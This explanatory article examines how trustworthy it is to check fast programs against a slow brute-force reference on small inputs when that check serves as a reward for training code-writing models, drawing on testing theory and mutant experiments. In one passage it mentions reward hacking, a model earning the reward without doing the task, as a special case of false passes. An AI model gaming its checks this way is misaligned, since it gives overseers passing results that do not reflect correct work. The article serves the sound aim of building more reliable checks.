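# Checking fast programs against a slow reference on small inputs: how trustworthy is it as a training reward?

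## What a small-case reference check is

A small-case reference check tests a fast program, the candidate, by comparing its answers with those of a slow program for the same task, the reference. The reference is so simple that its answers count as correct. Both programs run on the same inputs, all small enough for the reference to finish, and the candidate fails if any of the answers differ.

Companies now use checks of this kind to train language models to write code. The model writes a program, an automatic checker runs it against hidden tests, and the model receives a reward if the program passes. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, call this recipe "now established". They took the expected answers to their tests from agreement among programs that human contestants had submitted. A newly invented problem has no such submissions, so a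 slow reference is the natural substitute.

### The test oracle problem

Deciding whether a program's output is right can be very hard. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) called it the "ugliest problem in testing". A test oracle is whatever makes that decision. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle may be a person checking by hand, a formal specification, or a rule as crude as McKeeman's remark that a crash is never the right answer. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding an oracle that is both practical and reliable. People are slow, formal specifications seldom exist, and a rule about crashes misses every program that finishes normally but gives a wrong answer.

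A second program can fill the gap. Barr and colleagues use the term pseudo-oracle, which they credit to Davis and Weyuker, for an independent version of the same program, such as one written by another team or in another programming language. The reference program is a pseudo-oracle that is allowed to be slow. For many algorithmic tasks, this means the programmer doesn't need a clever idea and can write a program that lists every possible solution and picks the best.

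*ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much more often a model writes a correct program when the program is allowed to be slow. ChatGPT was asked to solve programming problems once efficiently and once by the most straightforward method, ignoring the time limit. On problems from the practice site LeetCode, the straightforward programs were correct 88.5% of the time and the efficient ones 41.2%. On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were 72.0% and 7.9%. The graders lifted the time limits for both kinds, so the gap is in correctness, not speed. There was no such gap on HumanEval, a set of simple exercises that need no algorithm (70.1% against 72.5%). Models have improved enormously since 2023, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but exhaustive search still takes much less insight than an efficient algorithm, which is the reason for the gap.

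In one of their problems, a garage has several mechanics, and a mechanic of rank r needs r·n² minutes to repair n cars. The task is to find the shortest time in which they can repair all the cars. The efficient solution runs a binary search over the finishing time. The reference tries every way of dividing the cars among the mechanics, which takes exponential time but leaves little room for a mistake.

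### Differential testing

The check is based on differential testing, which runs two or more programs for the same task on the same inputs and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. The name comes from McKeeman, who tested C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. No one could say in advance what a randomly generated C program should print, but McKeeman could compile it with several compilers. If one result differed from the others, there was probably a bug. The method uses computer time to save human effort. McKeeman compared it to particle physics, where researchers go through millions of boring events to find a few interesting ones.

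Two of McKeeman's warnings about testing compilers apply directly to small-case reference checks. The first is that random inputs are mostly wasted, because a compiler rejects a random string of characters before its later stages run. McKeeman therefore built test programs at seven levels of quality, from plain character sequences to valid programs that resembled real ones. The second is that two outputs can differ and both be right, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler.

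When compilers are compared with each other, none is assumed to be correct, so a disagreement only shows that something should be investigated. A small-case reference check treats the reference as correct and counts every disagreement against the candidate. This makes the verdict automatic, which a training run needs, but it also means that nobody examines the disagreements.

### The steps, with a problem about coins

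One example is the task of paying an amount with as few coins as possible. An input consists of a set of coin values, each available in any quantity, and an amount. The candidate is greedy, meaning it always takes the largest coin that still fits. This always works with ordinary US coins but can fail without the nickel. To pay 40 cents from coins of 25, 10 and 1, the greedy method uses seven coins (25, 10 and five ones), while four dimes would do. A person might easily overlook this error. The reference tries all combinations of coins that add up to the amount and reports the smallest number of coins.

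The check begins by generating small, valid inputs within a chosen size bound, called the scope. For example, suppose the coin set always contains 1 and can also include any of 2, 3 and 4, which gives eight possible sets, and the amount runs from 1 to 6. That makes 48 inputs. Every set contains 1 because some amounts would otherwise have no solution, which would make those inputs invalid. Running all 48 is an exhaustive check of this scope. Richer tasks have too many inputs to run them all, so testers use a sample. Zhang and colleagues had a model write a generator of random inputs and capped the length of each input variable at 10. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a validator, a small program that rejects any input that breaks the rules of the problem.

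Next, both programs run. For coins 1, 3, 4 and amount 6, the reference finds four ways to pay: six ones, a three and three ones, a four and two ones, or two threes. The last uses the fewest coins, two. The candidate takes the four first and ends up using three coins. Listing every way to pay is quick for this input but becomes impractical for larger ones. If every coin value from 1 to 100 existed, there would be 190,569,292 ways to pay 100. A card-game reference described by He and colleagues becomes unusable when a row has more than about ten cards.

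The check then compares the two programs' answers, which agree on 47 of the 48 inputs. They differ on coins 1, 3, 4 and amount 6. This is a counterexample, an input on which the candidate's answer is wrong. The comparison is trivial here because each answer is a single number. When a task allows several right answers, a separate program has to decide whether two outputs are equivalent. In the dataset of He and colleagues, 25.4% of the problems need such a program.

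Last, the check turns the comparisons into a score, usually all or nothing. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training models for competitive programming, sets R = 1 if k* = |T| and R = 0 otherwise, where |T| is the number of tests and k* is the number the program passes before its first failure. The paper also considers partial credit, either k*/|T| or its square. With partial credit, the greedy program's score would depend on the order of the tests. Under k*/|T|, it would earn 47/48, or about 0.98, if the input it fails came last, and 0 if that input came first. The all-or-nothing rule gives it 0 in either case.

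This example shows how easily a small-case check can miss a fault. If the largest amount is lowered from 6 to 5, 40 inputs remain, and the greedy program passes an exhaustive check because it agrees with the reference on all of them. If the amounts still go up to 6 but only ten of the 48 inputs are tested at random, the check misses the fault 79% of the time. Yet the fault is not rare, since with coins 1, 3 and 4 the greedy method also fails at 10, 14, 18 and every fourth amount after that. The small-scope hypothesis is that most faults cause a failure on some small input. Researchers test it empirically with mutants, which are copies of a correct program with one small planted change.

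The check doesn't measure speed, so the slow reference itself would pass. Trainers who want fast programs have to add something, such as a large input with a time limit. In the version that He and colleagues propose for problems without known solutions, a program passes the large test if it prints any output in time.

### Wrong verdicts

The check can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a wrong program that the check accepts, like the greedy program when the amounts stop at 5. A false fail is a correct program that the check rejects. Suppose the task asked for the coins themselves and the check compared the outputs character by character. With coins 1, 2, 3 and 4, a candidate could pay 6 as 3 + 3 and the reference as 4 + 2. The candidate would fail even though both answers are optimal.

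Two ratios summarise how often this happens over a collection of programs:

- precision = correct programs that the check accepts / all programs that the check accepts
- recall = correct programs that the check accepts / all correct programs

Of 100 programs for the coin task, 60 might be correct and 40 greedy. A check with amounts up to 5 accepts all of them, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 100%. Raising the limit to 6 makes the check reject the greedy programs, which increases precision to 100%. If the comparison is also too literal and rejects 15 of the correct programs, precision stays at 100% and recall drops to 75%.

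Precision in practice can be far lower than 60%. He and colleagues ran the tests of TACO, an earlier collection of programming problems, on programs by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They counted a program as correct only if it was also fast enough. On the hardest problems, recall was 90% but precision was 17.8%, so fewer than one in five accepted programs was correct. With programs by the stronger GPT-4o, precision was 63.3% on problems of the same difficulty. Precision therefore depends on the mix of programs being checked as well as on the tests, and that mix keeps changing during training.

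### The check as a training reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a reward that an automatic check computes. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, took an existing method of training on human preferences and replaced the reward model, a network that imitates human judgement, with a verification function. Its examples were mathematics and instructions that a program can confirm were followed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) also lists pass-or-fail tests for code among the typical cases. According to the same survey, most RLVR systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the model writes a group of programs, 32 in the runs of He and colleagues, and the check scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by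 the group's standard deviation. It then makes the model more likely to write programs that scored above the average and less likely to write those that scored below it.

Suppose a group of eight programs for the coin task has two that are correct, two that are greedy and four that crash. If the check covers amounts up to 6, only the correct two score 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct program gets an adjusted score of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the check stops at 5, the greedy programs also score 1, and they get the same adjusted score as the correct ones, +1. When all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO assigns one value to every token of an answer, so a program's good and bad lines are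 reinforced or discouraged together.

The model therefore learns from the check's errors. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, writes that false passes reinforce incorrect behaviour and false fails penalise correct behaviour. The team counts reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, as a special case of the false pass.

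How far such a reward can be trusted depends on whether the inputs expose errors, whether the reference is correct, and how training responds to the errors the check misses. In the coin task, only one of the 48 inputs exposes the greedy program. If the reference were greedy too, the two programs would agree on all 48 inputs and the check would pass. A tester who misses the greedy program lets one faulty program through, but a training run may generate it again in the next group, and GRPO can make it more likely each time it passes.

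## When small inputs are enough in theory

In the coin task, the greedy program was right on every amount up to 5 and failed at 6. A tester would like to know in advance where to stop, at a size such that any program that is right up to there is right everywhere. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, gave this wish an exact form. Their "regularity hypothesis" of level k is the statement that if a program is correct on all inputs of complexity at most k, then it is correct on all inputs. This is an assumption about the candidate, and passing the tests does not establish it. They write the general relation as

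H + Success(T) ⇒ Correctness(P, SP)

where P is the program, SP its specification, T the set of tests and H the set of hypotheses about the program. If a wrong program passes T, then it violates H. The more H assumes, the fewer tests T needs. With no assumptions, T has to contain every possible input, and if H already includes the program's correctness, T can be empty. A small-case reference check lies somewhere in between, with the reference program in the place of the specification. For programs in general, no computation can supply a suitable k. For a few narrow classes of program, a short proof can.

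### No bound for programs in general

The negative result relies on a candidate program that can be correct on small inputs and wrong on larger ones. Its construction starts with a correct program for some task and any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that either halts or runs forever. On an input of size n, the candidate simulates the machine for n steps. It then returns a wrong answer if the machine has halted and the correct answer otherwise.

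If the machine runs forever, this candidate is correct on every input. If the machine halts after t steps, the candidate is correct on all inputs smaller than t and wrong on all the others, so its smallest counterexample has size t. Suppose a procedure could compute, for any candidate, a size B such that the candidate, if it is wrong at all, fails on some input of size B or less. Anyone could then find out whether the machine ever halts by running it for B steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every machine halts, so no procedure can compute B for every candidate.

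Even tiny Turing machines can run for a very long time before halting. One with five states halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the candidate built from it would pass an exhaustive check of any scope below that size. Considering only fast programs doesn't exclude such candidates. Simulating n steps takes time roughly proportional to n, so if the original correct program was fast, the sabotaged one is too.

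Testing theorists reached the same limit by a different argument. According to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May, Goodenough and Gerhart proposed in 1975 that a rule for choosing tests should be reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one test set chosen by the rule passes all of them. It is valid if, for every error, the rule allows some test set that reveals it. If a rule had both properties, passing one of its test sets would prove a program correct. Howden showed a year later that no computable rule has both.

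Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, call a test set reliable for a program if agreement with the correct program on the set implies agreement everywhere. One counterexample is enough if the program is wrong, and the empty set is enough if it is correct, so every program has a reliable test set of at most one input. But choosing between the two requires knowing whether the program is correct.

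The result only rules out a guarantee for all programs. It leaves open how often ordinary mistakes show up on small inputs, which researchers measure by planting faults. Nobody writes programs that simulate a Turing machine to decide when to go wrong, but a single line that branches on the size of the input has the same effect.

### A finite list of possible programs

One way around the negative result is to assume that the candidate belongs to a known finite set of programs. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a technical report from Virginia Tech, proves that a finite set of tests then suffices. Each wrong program in the set disagrees with the reference on at least one input, so one such input per wrong program is enough to expose them all. This could take up to one test per program, but the report proves that the expected number is at most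 the logarithm of the size of the set.

The number of tests needed can be low. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 100^1000 texts of up to 1,000 characters, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 6,644. In principle, a few thousand well-chosen tests could show whether any program of that length is correct. In practice, nobody can choose them, because that would require knowing which programs differ from the reference.

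Bergadano and Gunetti apply the idea to programmer-written sets of plausible alternatives to the program under test. Their procedure looks for an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far, and then for an input on which the two differ. It adds this input to the tests and repeats until no alternative is left. Even here the search for a distinguishing input may never end, so their implementation stops after a time limit and treats the two programs as equivalent.

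### Finite automata

Finite automata allow a much better guarantee. A finite automaton reads a word one letter at a time and keeps only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. After the last letter it accepts or rejects the word. If an automaton with m states and one with n states disagree on any word, they disagree on one of length at most m + n − 2. *Remarks on separating words* (2011) states that this bound is the best possible and follows from the usual algorithm for minimising automata.

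*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives a proof by successive refinement. It pools the m + n states of both automata. Two states are in the same group at level i if no word of length i or less is accepted from one and rejected from the other. At level 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Moving up a level either splits some group or changes nothing.

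Once a level splits no group, no later level does either. Suppose that words of length i + 1 separate no states that shorter words had left together, and that some word of length i + 2 separates two states. After its first letter, the remaining i + 1 letters separate the two states that come next. By assumption, a word of length i or less already separates those. Adding the first letter back gives a word of length at most i + 1 that separates the original two. The splitting starts with two groups, ends with at most m + n, and adds at least one group at every level until it stops, so it takes at most m + n − 2 levels. If any word separates the two starting states, a word of length at most m + n − 2 does.

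Two small automata show that the bound can't be lowered. One has two states and accepts words of even length. The other has three states and accepts words whose length leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 3. Both accept words of length 0 and 2 and reject words of length 1. They first disagree at length 3, which is 2 + 3 − 2.

The reason is that an automaton has to use its states to count. To be right on all short words and wrong only on long ones, it needs enough states to tell the long words from the short ones. A limit on the number of states therefore limits how long the shortest word it gets wrong can be.

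For a reference with 5 states and a candidate with at most 10, the longest words to test have 13 letters. With a two-letter alphabet, there are 16,383 words of up to 13 letters, which a computer checks in an instant. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) mentions a cruder argument that limits the length only to the square of the number of states. With 15 states in total, that would mean testing words of up to 225 letters, and there are more than 10^67 of those.

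The tester must know how many states the candidate has. Any program with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton in principle, but even 64 bytes allow 2^512 states. The theorem still gives a bound for such a program, but the bound is too large for anyone to test up to it.

### Polynomials

Suppose the task is to add up the squares of the integers from 1 to n. The reference uses a loop and the candidate uses a formula. If the tester knows that both compute polynomials in n of degree at most 3, then matching outputs on four inputs, such as n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, prove that they agree for every n. This is because the difference between the two is also a polynomial of degree at most 3, which can have at most three roots unless it is zero everywhere. In general, d + 1 tests are enough for polynomials of degree at most d.

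Three tests would not be enough here. If the candidate's formula contained an extra term n(n − 1)(n − 2), it would still be right at 0, 1 and 2. At 3 it would return 20 instead of 14.

With several variables, counting points no longer works, because a polynomial such as x − y is zero at infinitely many points without being zero everywhere. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. If a polynomial of total degree d is not zero everywhere, and the value of each variable is drawn at random from a set S of numbers, then the polynomial is zero with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set.

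The proof adds one variable at a time. With a single variable, at most d of the values in S are roots. With more variables, let x be one of them and k its highest power in the polynomial. The coefficient of x^k is a polynomial in the other variables with degree at most d − k, so it is zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it is not zero, fixing the other variables leaves a polynomial of degree k in x, and the random x is a root with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

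If the difference between candidate and reference is a polynomial of degree 10, and each variable is drawn at random from the numbers 0 to 999, one test misses an error at most 1% of the time. Three independent tests all miss it at most once in a million. But using smaller numbers can remove this guarantee. If the values only run from 0 to 9, the bound rises to 10/10, which gives no protection. For example, the polynomial x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 9) has degree 10 and is zero at all ten values, so no test would detect it.

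### Sorting networks and AlphaDev

A comparator network sorts a list of fixed length by comparing the values at pairs of positions and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. The sequence of pairs doesn't depend on the data. The zero-one principle is that a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s of its length also sorts every other list of that length. Checking a ten-item network therefore takes 1,024 tests instead of one for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

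The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a network sorts all lists of 0s and 1s, but on some other list it places a larger value b before a smaller value a. Replace every value in that list with 1 if it is at least b, and with 0 otherwise. This replacement never reverses the order of two values, so each comparator's output is the same whether the values are replaced before or after the comparison. So on the new list, the network puts the 1 that replaced b before the 0 that replaced a, which contradicts the assumption that it sorts all lists of 0s and 1s.

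Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues made this principle part of a training reward in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained a system called AlphaDev to write very short sorting routines in assembly language, the low-level instructions a processor carries out. The reward combined correctness on a set of test lists with speed, or with program length as a stand-in for speed. The routines for three, four and five items were added to the LLVM standard C++ library.

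Each of these routines sorts a fixed, small number of items, so small inputs are the only inputs it receives. The routine only copies and compares values, so only their relative order affects the result. Three values can be ordered in 13 ways: six with no ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three equal. According to the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues, the correctness test ran each program on all such orders, which number 75 for four items and 541 for five. Passing this test amounts to a proof that the routine sorts correctly. The test does not cover the surrounding code in the larger sorting functions that call these routines.

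Six items have 4,683 possible orders, enough to slow the training considerably, and eight have 545,835. The researchers wanted to use the zero-one principle to reduce these to 64 and 256 tests. But the principle applies to comparator networks, and AlphaDev's programs are not comparator networks because they contain conditional moves. A conditional move copies a value depending on the result of the last comparison, even if that comparison involved other values. One 26-instruction program the researchers present sorts all sixteen lists of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Without further precautions, a reward based on 0s and 1s would have given this program a perfect score.

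They restored the principle by restricting the programs. A conditional move is safe if the values it involves lie within the range of the two values last compared. Checking this directly would again require testing all the orders, so they proved that a simpler condition is enough. Whenever the last comparison on a list of 0s and 1s was a tie, both values in the conditional move must equal the tied value. Checking this condition requires only the short set of tests, though it may also exclude some good programs.

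The same system produced a routine without any such guarantee. It decodes integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, from five-byte inputs. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and Mankowitz and colleagues tested the routine on 80 that cover common uses. Passing those tests is evidence that the routine handles the rest correctly only if the 80 inputs are representative.

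### The coin example with larger coins

For the greedy coin program, a theorem gives the exact point where checking can stop. Kozen and Zaks (1991) proved in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem* that if the greedy method ever fails for a fixed set of coins that includes 1, it fails on some amount below the sum of the two largest coins. So for coins of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, if the greedy method is right on every amount below 150, it is right on all amounts.

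To see why, take an amount x of at least this sum, and assume that greedy is optimal for all smaller amounts. Then some optimal payment of x includes the largest coin. If an optimal payment lacks that coin, remove any one of its coins. The remainder is still worth at least as much as the largest coin, so greedy pays it optimally and uses the largest coin. Adding the removed coin back gives an optimal payment of x that includes the largest coin. Greedy also takes that coin first and, by assumption, pays the rest optimally, so it is optimal for x.

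How large the first failure is depends on the coins. With coins 1, k and k + 1, where k is greater than 2, it comes at exactly 2k:

- Below k, only ones fit, so there is nothing to get wrong. The amounts k and k + 1 each take a single coin.
- Between k + 2 and 2k − 1, greedy takes the coin k + 1 and makes up the rest with ones. The alternative is a single coin k with one more 1, which is worse, and two coins of k are already too much.
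- At 2k, greedy takes k + 1 and then k − 1 ones, for a total of k coins. Two coins of k would do.

When k = 3, the coins are 1, 3 and 4, and the greedy algorithm first fails at 6. When k = 1,000, the coins are 1, 1,000 and 1,001, and it is correct for every amount up to 1,999. At 2,000 it pays with 1,000 coins instead of two.

The reference could easily handle this amount, because there are only four ways to pay 2,000 with these coins, the same number as for paying 6 with coins of 1, 3 and 4. The tests miss the fault only because the limit on the amount is too low. If the coin set is also part of the input, the same error shows up at amount 6 with coins 1, 3 and 4. Testers therefore gain a lot by varying every part of the input, including parts that usually stay the same in practice.

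The theorem applies only to a program that really is greedy. If an unknown program agrees with greedy on small amounts, the theorem doesn't tell us at what amount we can stop testing it.

### What random samples can guarantee

When there are too many inputs for an exhaustive check, statistics can replace some of the assumptions about the program. If a candidate fails on a share p of the inputs that the test generator produces, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a candidate passes all n tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 passes the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

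The confidence level applies to one program chosen before anyone draws the tests, but a training run checks many programs. If 1,000 programs each had a failure rate of 3/n, about 50 of them would pass all n tests.

The larger limitation is that the failure rate covers only inputs the generator can produce. If it never produces inputs of a certain size, failures at that size don't affect the rate. To extend the result to larger inputs, the tester has to assume that the program behaves on them as it does on small ones, which is the regularity hypothesis again.

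The coins 1, 1,000 and 1,001 show how wrong this assumption can be. If a tester draws 3,000 amounts at random between 1 and 1,999, greedy passes them all, and the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. That is correct for this range, where greedy never fails, but above one million it fails on more than 99% of amounts. For example, it pays 1,000,500 with 1,500 coins, when 1,000 coins would be enough (500 of 1,000 and 500 of 1,001).

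## How many planted faults small inputs reveal

The small-scope hypothesis is only that most faults show on some small input, so it is weaker than the regularity hypothesis. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, credit it to a 1996 paper by Daniel Jackson and Craig Damon.

Experiments on the hypothesis all follow a similar plan. Researchers make a few hundred mutants of a correct program and test each mutant on all valid inputs within a scope. A mutant counts as killed if it gives a wrong answer on at least one input. Most of the experiments use the original program's output as the right answer, so each of these is in effect a check of a few hundred wrong candidates against a reference on small inputs.

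The kill rate is the share of mutants killed, and it rarely reaches 100%. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, for example because the changed line doesn't affect the result. No input can kill these equivalent mutants. Someone who understands the program has to distinguish them from faulty mutants that the tests missed, and this judgment is the weakest part of most of the experiments.

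### Ten data structures

In the standard experiment, *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003), Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested ten Java data structures, such as lists, heaps and search trees. Their tool made 205 to 297 mutants of each by replacing an operator, variable or method call with another of a compatible type. A mutant also counted as killed if it damaged the data structure, ran out of memory or took far longer than the original.

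Scope k means roughly that a structure has at most k elements, with values from a set of k. Even at small scopes, most candidate inputs are invalid. There are 1,769,472 ways to fill in the fields of a search tree at scope 3, but only 15 different valid trees. A program called Korat found the valid ones by running a validity test written by the programmer. When the test rejected a candidate, Korat recorded which fields the test had read and skipped all other candidates with the same values in those fields.

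The table gives the kill rates in percent. The largest scope tested is s, and the random sample has as many inputs as scope s − 1.

| Data structure | Mutants | s | All of scope 3 | All of scope s − 1 | Random sample of scope s | All of scope s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree | 272 | 7 | 79.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Disjoint sets | 243 | 5 | 88.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Array heap | 274 | 7 | 69.7 | 96.4 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
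| Binomial heap | 292 | 7 | 89.7 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Fibonacci heap | 297 | 5 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| Linked list | 244 | 7 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Sorted list | 231 | 7 | 90.0 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
| Red-black tree | 293 | 7 | 61.1 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Hash set | 244 | 7 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| Name tree | 205 | 5 | 75.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

Scope 3 already kills 81% of the 2,595 mutants, and the largest scopes kill 95%. The final rate is above 90% for all ten structures except the Fibonacci heap and the red-black tree. Marinov and colleagues examined some of the survivors of both. They had written the Fibonacci heap themselves, and every survivor they examined in it was equivalent to the original. They did not know the red-black tree code well enough to be sure that all of its survivors were equivalent, but these also survived scope 8.

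In five of the ten structures, the detection rate was still rising at the last step. In four of them, the gain was only one to five mutants each. In the fifth, the Fibonacci heap, 22 mutants that had passed every test up to scope 4 failed at scope 5.

The search tree shows why an extra element can matter. At scope 5 the tests ran every line and branch of the code, but they missed two faulty mutants until scope 6. One kind of fault that can survive full coverage is in the deletion code. To delete a node with two children, the program goes to the left child and then loops, moving right until it is near the end of the branch. In the mutant, each pass of the loop returns to the same node, so the program works if one pass is enough but never stops if it needs two. Marinov and colleagues write that a tree of five nodes exposes this fault, but the code in their appendix needs six: the deleted node,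 its right child, its left child and three more in a chain. With five nodes the loop runs once, which is enough for full coverage.

### How large the small inputs have to be

Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with answer-set programs, which are lists of logical rules. A solver uses the rules to find all the solutions to a problem, such as every way to colour a graph so that neighbouring nodes have different colours. The scope is the number of different objects in the input, such as nodes and colours. The researchers took 20 programs from a solver competition and made 31 to 298 mutants of each by changes such as deleting a rule, renaming a variable or changing a number by one.

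At the largest scopes (3 to 13 objects), the kill rates were between 67% and 100%, and above 90% for half of the programs. Oetsch and colleagues conclude that nearly all the surviving mutants are equivalent to the originals. They base this on finding that larger scopes eventually killed no more mutants, and that the survivors they inspected by hand, in some cases only a random sample, were equivalent. However, their tables do not show the kill rates levelling off. For 19 of the 20 programs, the rate rises between the last two scopes listed, in one case from 47% to 75%.

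The kill rate can also jump sharply when the scope increases by one. For a program that solves a labyrinth puzzle, it rose from 7% at scope 7 to 94% at scope 8. The researchers estimate that there are at least 8.7 trillion inputs at scope 7, and most of the mutants were right on all of them. The number of inputs tested is therefore weak evidence of whether the scope is large enough.

As a rule of thumb, Oetsch and colleagues suggest a scope larger than the number of objects named in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule. None of their programs needed more than a few objects beyond that. This makes sense, because a rule about three nodes may go wrong only when there are three different nodes. But a tester has to read the program to find these numbers, and ordinary code has no equally simple count.

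Their method also compared each mutant with a correct program across all solutions, which testers often cannot do. A re-evaluation published in 2025 used actual test oracles instead. Small scopes could still reveal a high proportion of the errors, but the results depended on the benchmark and having a suitable oracle.

Chin and Pearce (2021) found clearer cases of scopes that were too small. They tested 1,826 mutants of 31 programs in Whiley, a language in which each function has a formal specification, and used the specifications as the oracle. Their largest scope covered integers from −4 to 4 and arrays of up to four items. Their tic-tac-toe program represents the board as an array of nine squares, so their tool never produced a valid board and detected only about 12% of the mutants. A program for giving change needed arrays of length 8, and the tool detected about 10% of its mutants. In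 a calendar program, one mutant replaced "day ≤ 29" with "day < 29", which no integer up to 4 can reveal.

For 23 of the 31 programs, the best result came at a middle scope, with integers from −2 to 2 and at most two items per array. This is partly an effect of the time limit, which makes it weaker evidence for very small inputs. The researchers stopped each test after 60 seconds and counted a timeout as a miss, so larger scopes lost points for being slow. They also inspected 33 mutants that survived every setting. Nine contained a fault that some input would reveal, so surviving every setting doesn't show that a mutant is harmless.

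### Finding the small counterexample

Even if a small counterexample exists, a sample of small inputs may not contain it. In the coin task, ten random tests usually miss the only counterexample. If inputs can repeat, finding it with 95% probability takes 143 random tests, about three times as many as running all 48 inputs.

The small-scope hypothesis is only about whether small counterexamples exist, and some of the evidence for it doesn't show how likely sampling is to find them. One of the programs tested by Oetsch and colleagues finds knight's tours on a chessboard and has more than 10^44 possible inputs at scope 7. No computer could run them all, so the researchers had a solver search for any input on which the mutant and the original differ. The 78% of mutants killed this way do have small counterexamples, but a tester who draws a few thousand inputs might find none of them.

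Marinov and colleagues compared exhaustive tests with random ones and concluded that the exhaustive tests were better, but the difference is slight. In the table, the random sample from the larger scope did worse for five structures, by at most one percentage point, and equally well for three. It did better for the name tree, by 2.0 points, and for the Fibonacci heap, by 5.4.

These samples were also large, with 3,924 to 159,642 inputs. If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 3,924 random tests find it 98% of the time, while 100 tests find it less than 10% of the time. Good results from samples of this size are no evidence that a few dozen random tests would be enough.

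Chin and Pearce's experiments show that sampling can help or hurt. For a program that matches pairs in a graph, testing a tenth of the inputs instead of all of them halved the detection rate, from 76% to 38%, because the sample left out inputs that expose some of the mutants. For a heap, an exhaustive check with up to three items per array detected 73% of the mutants, while a sample of one input in a thousand with up to four items detected 96%. The sample did better because some mutants fail only on inputs outside the smaller scope.

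*Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared ready-made testing tools on hand-planted faults, each known to break some property the program should have. A tool solved a task if it found the fault within a minute in all ten attempts. LeanCheck, which lists inputs in order from the smallest up and so gives the same result every time, solved 82% of the tasks. QuickCheck, which draws inputs at random, solved 74%. For ten of the 13 tasks that only LeanCheck solved, QuickCheck found the fault in some attempts but not all.

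But the order has to be good, because a tool that doesn't reach the end of a scope tests only the inputs it lists first. SmallCheck also lists inputs systematically, yet it solved only 35% of the tasks, partly because it moves on to larger inputs too early. Its first thousand binary trees include some with ten nodes, and only 1% are valid search trees. LeanCheck's first thousand have at most four nodes, and 13% are valid. When the researchers made SmallCheck list numbers before trees rather than after, it solved 17 more tasks.

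The best strategy was a random generator that Keles and colleagues wrote by hand to produce only valid inputs, which solved every task. On these tasks, having valid inputs mattered more than whether the tool listed them or drew them at random.

### When larger inputs are better

Keles and colleagues tested search trees of 3 to 30 nodes and found that small trees were generally enough to find the faults. For some faults, large trees were much worse. The study was testing the idea that large random inputs are better, which many testers believe because each one exercises a program in many ways at once.

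In the most extreme case, the faulty program deletes a key only if it is at the root of the tree. The test deletes two keys in both orders and compares the results. The results differ only if one key is at the root and the other moves up to replace it. If both keys are drawn at random from 1 to 2n, where n is the number of nodes in the tree, the probability of this is about 1/(2n²), or one test in 18 for a tree of three nodes and one in 1,800 for a tree of 30. Another fault shows only if two randomly chosen keys are equal, which happens in one test in six for the small tree and one in 60 for the large one.

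Coincidences are common in small inputs. With few values to choose from, two keys are often equal, a key is often at the root, and a list often contains ties. If a fault depends on such a coincidence, tests on small inputs reveal it faster, and each test also takes less time to run.

In compilers, by contrast, small inputs reveal fewer faults than larger ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, which generates random C programs for differential testing. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had some. To find the best program size, they ran Csmith for 24 hours at each of several sizes and counted the different ways the compilers crashed. Programs of about 81 kilobytes, or thousands of lines of code, triggered the most. Small programs triggered fewer, even though far more of them could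 be tested in a day.

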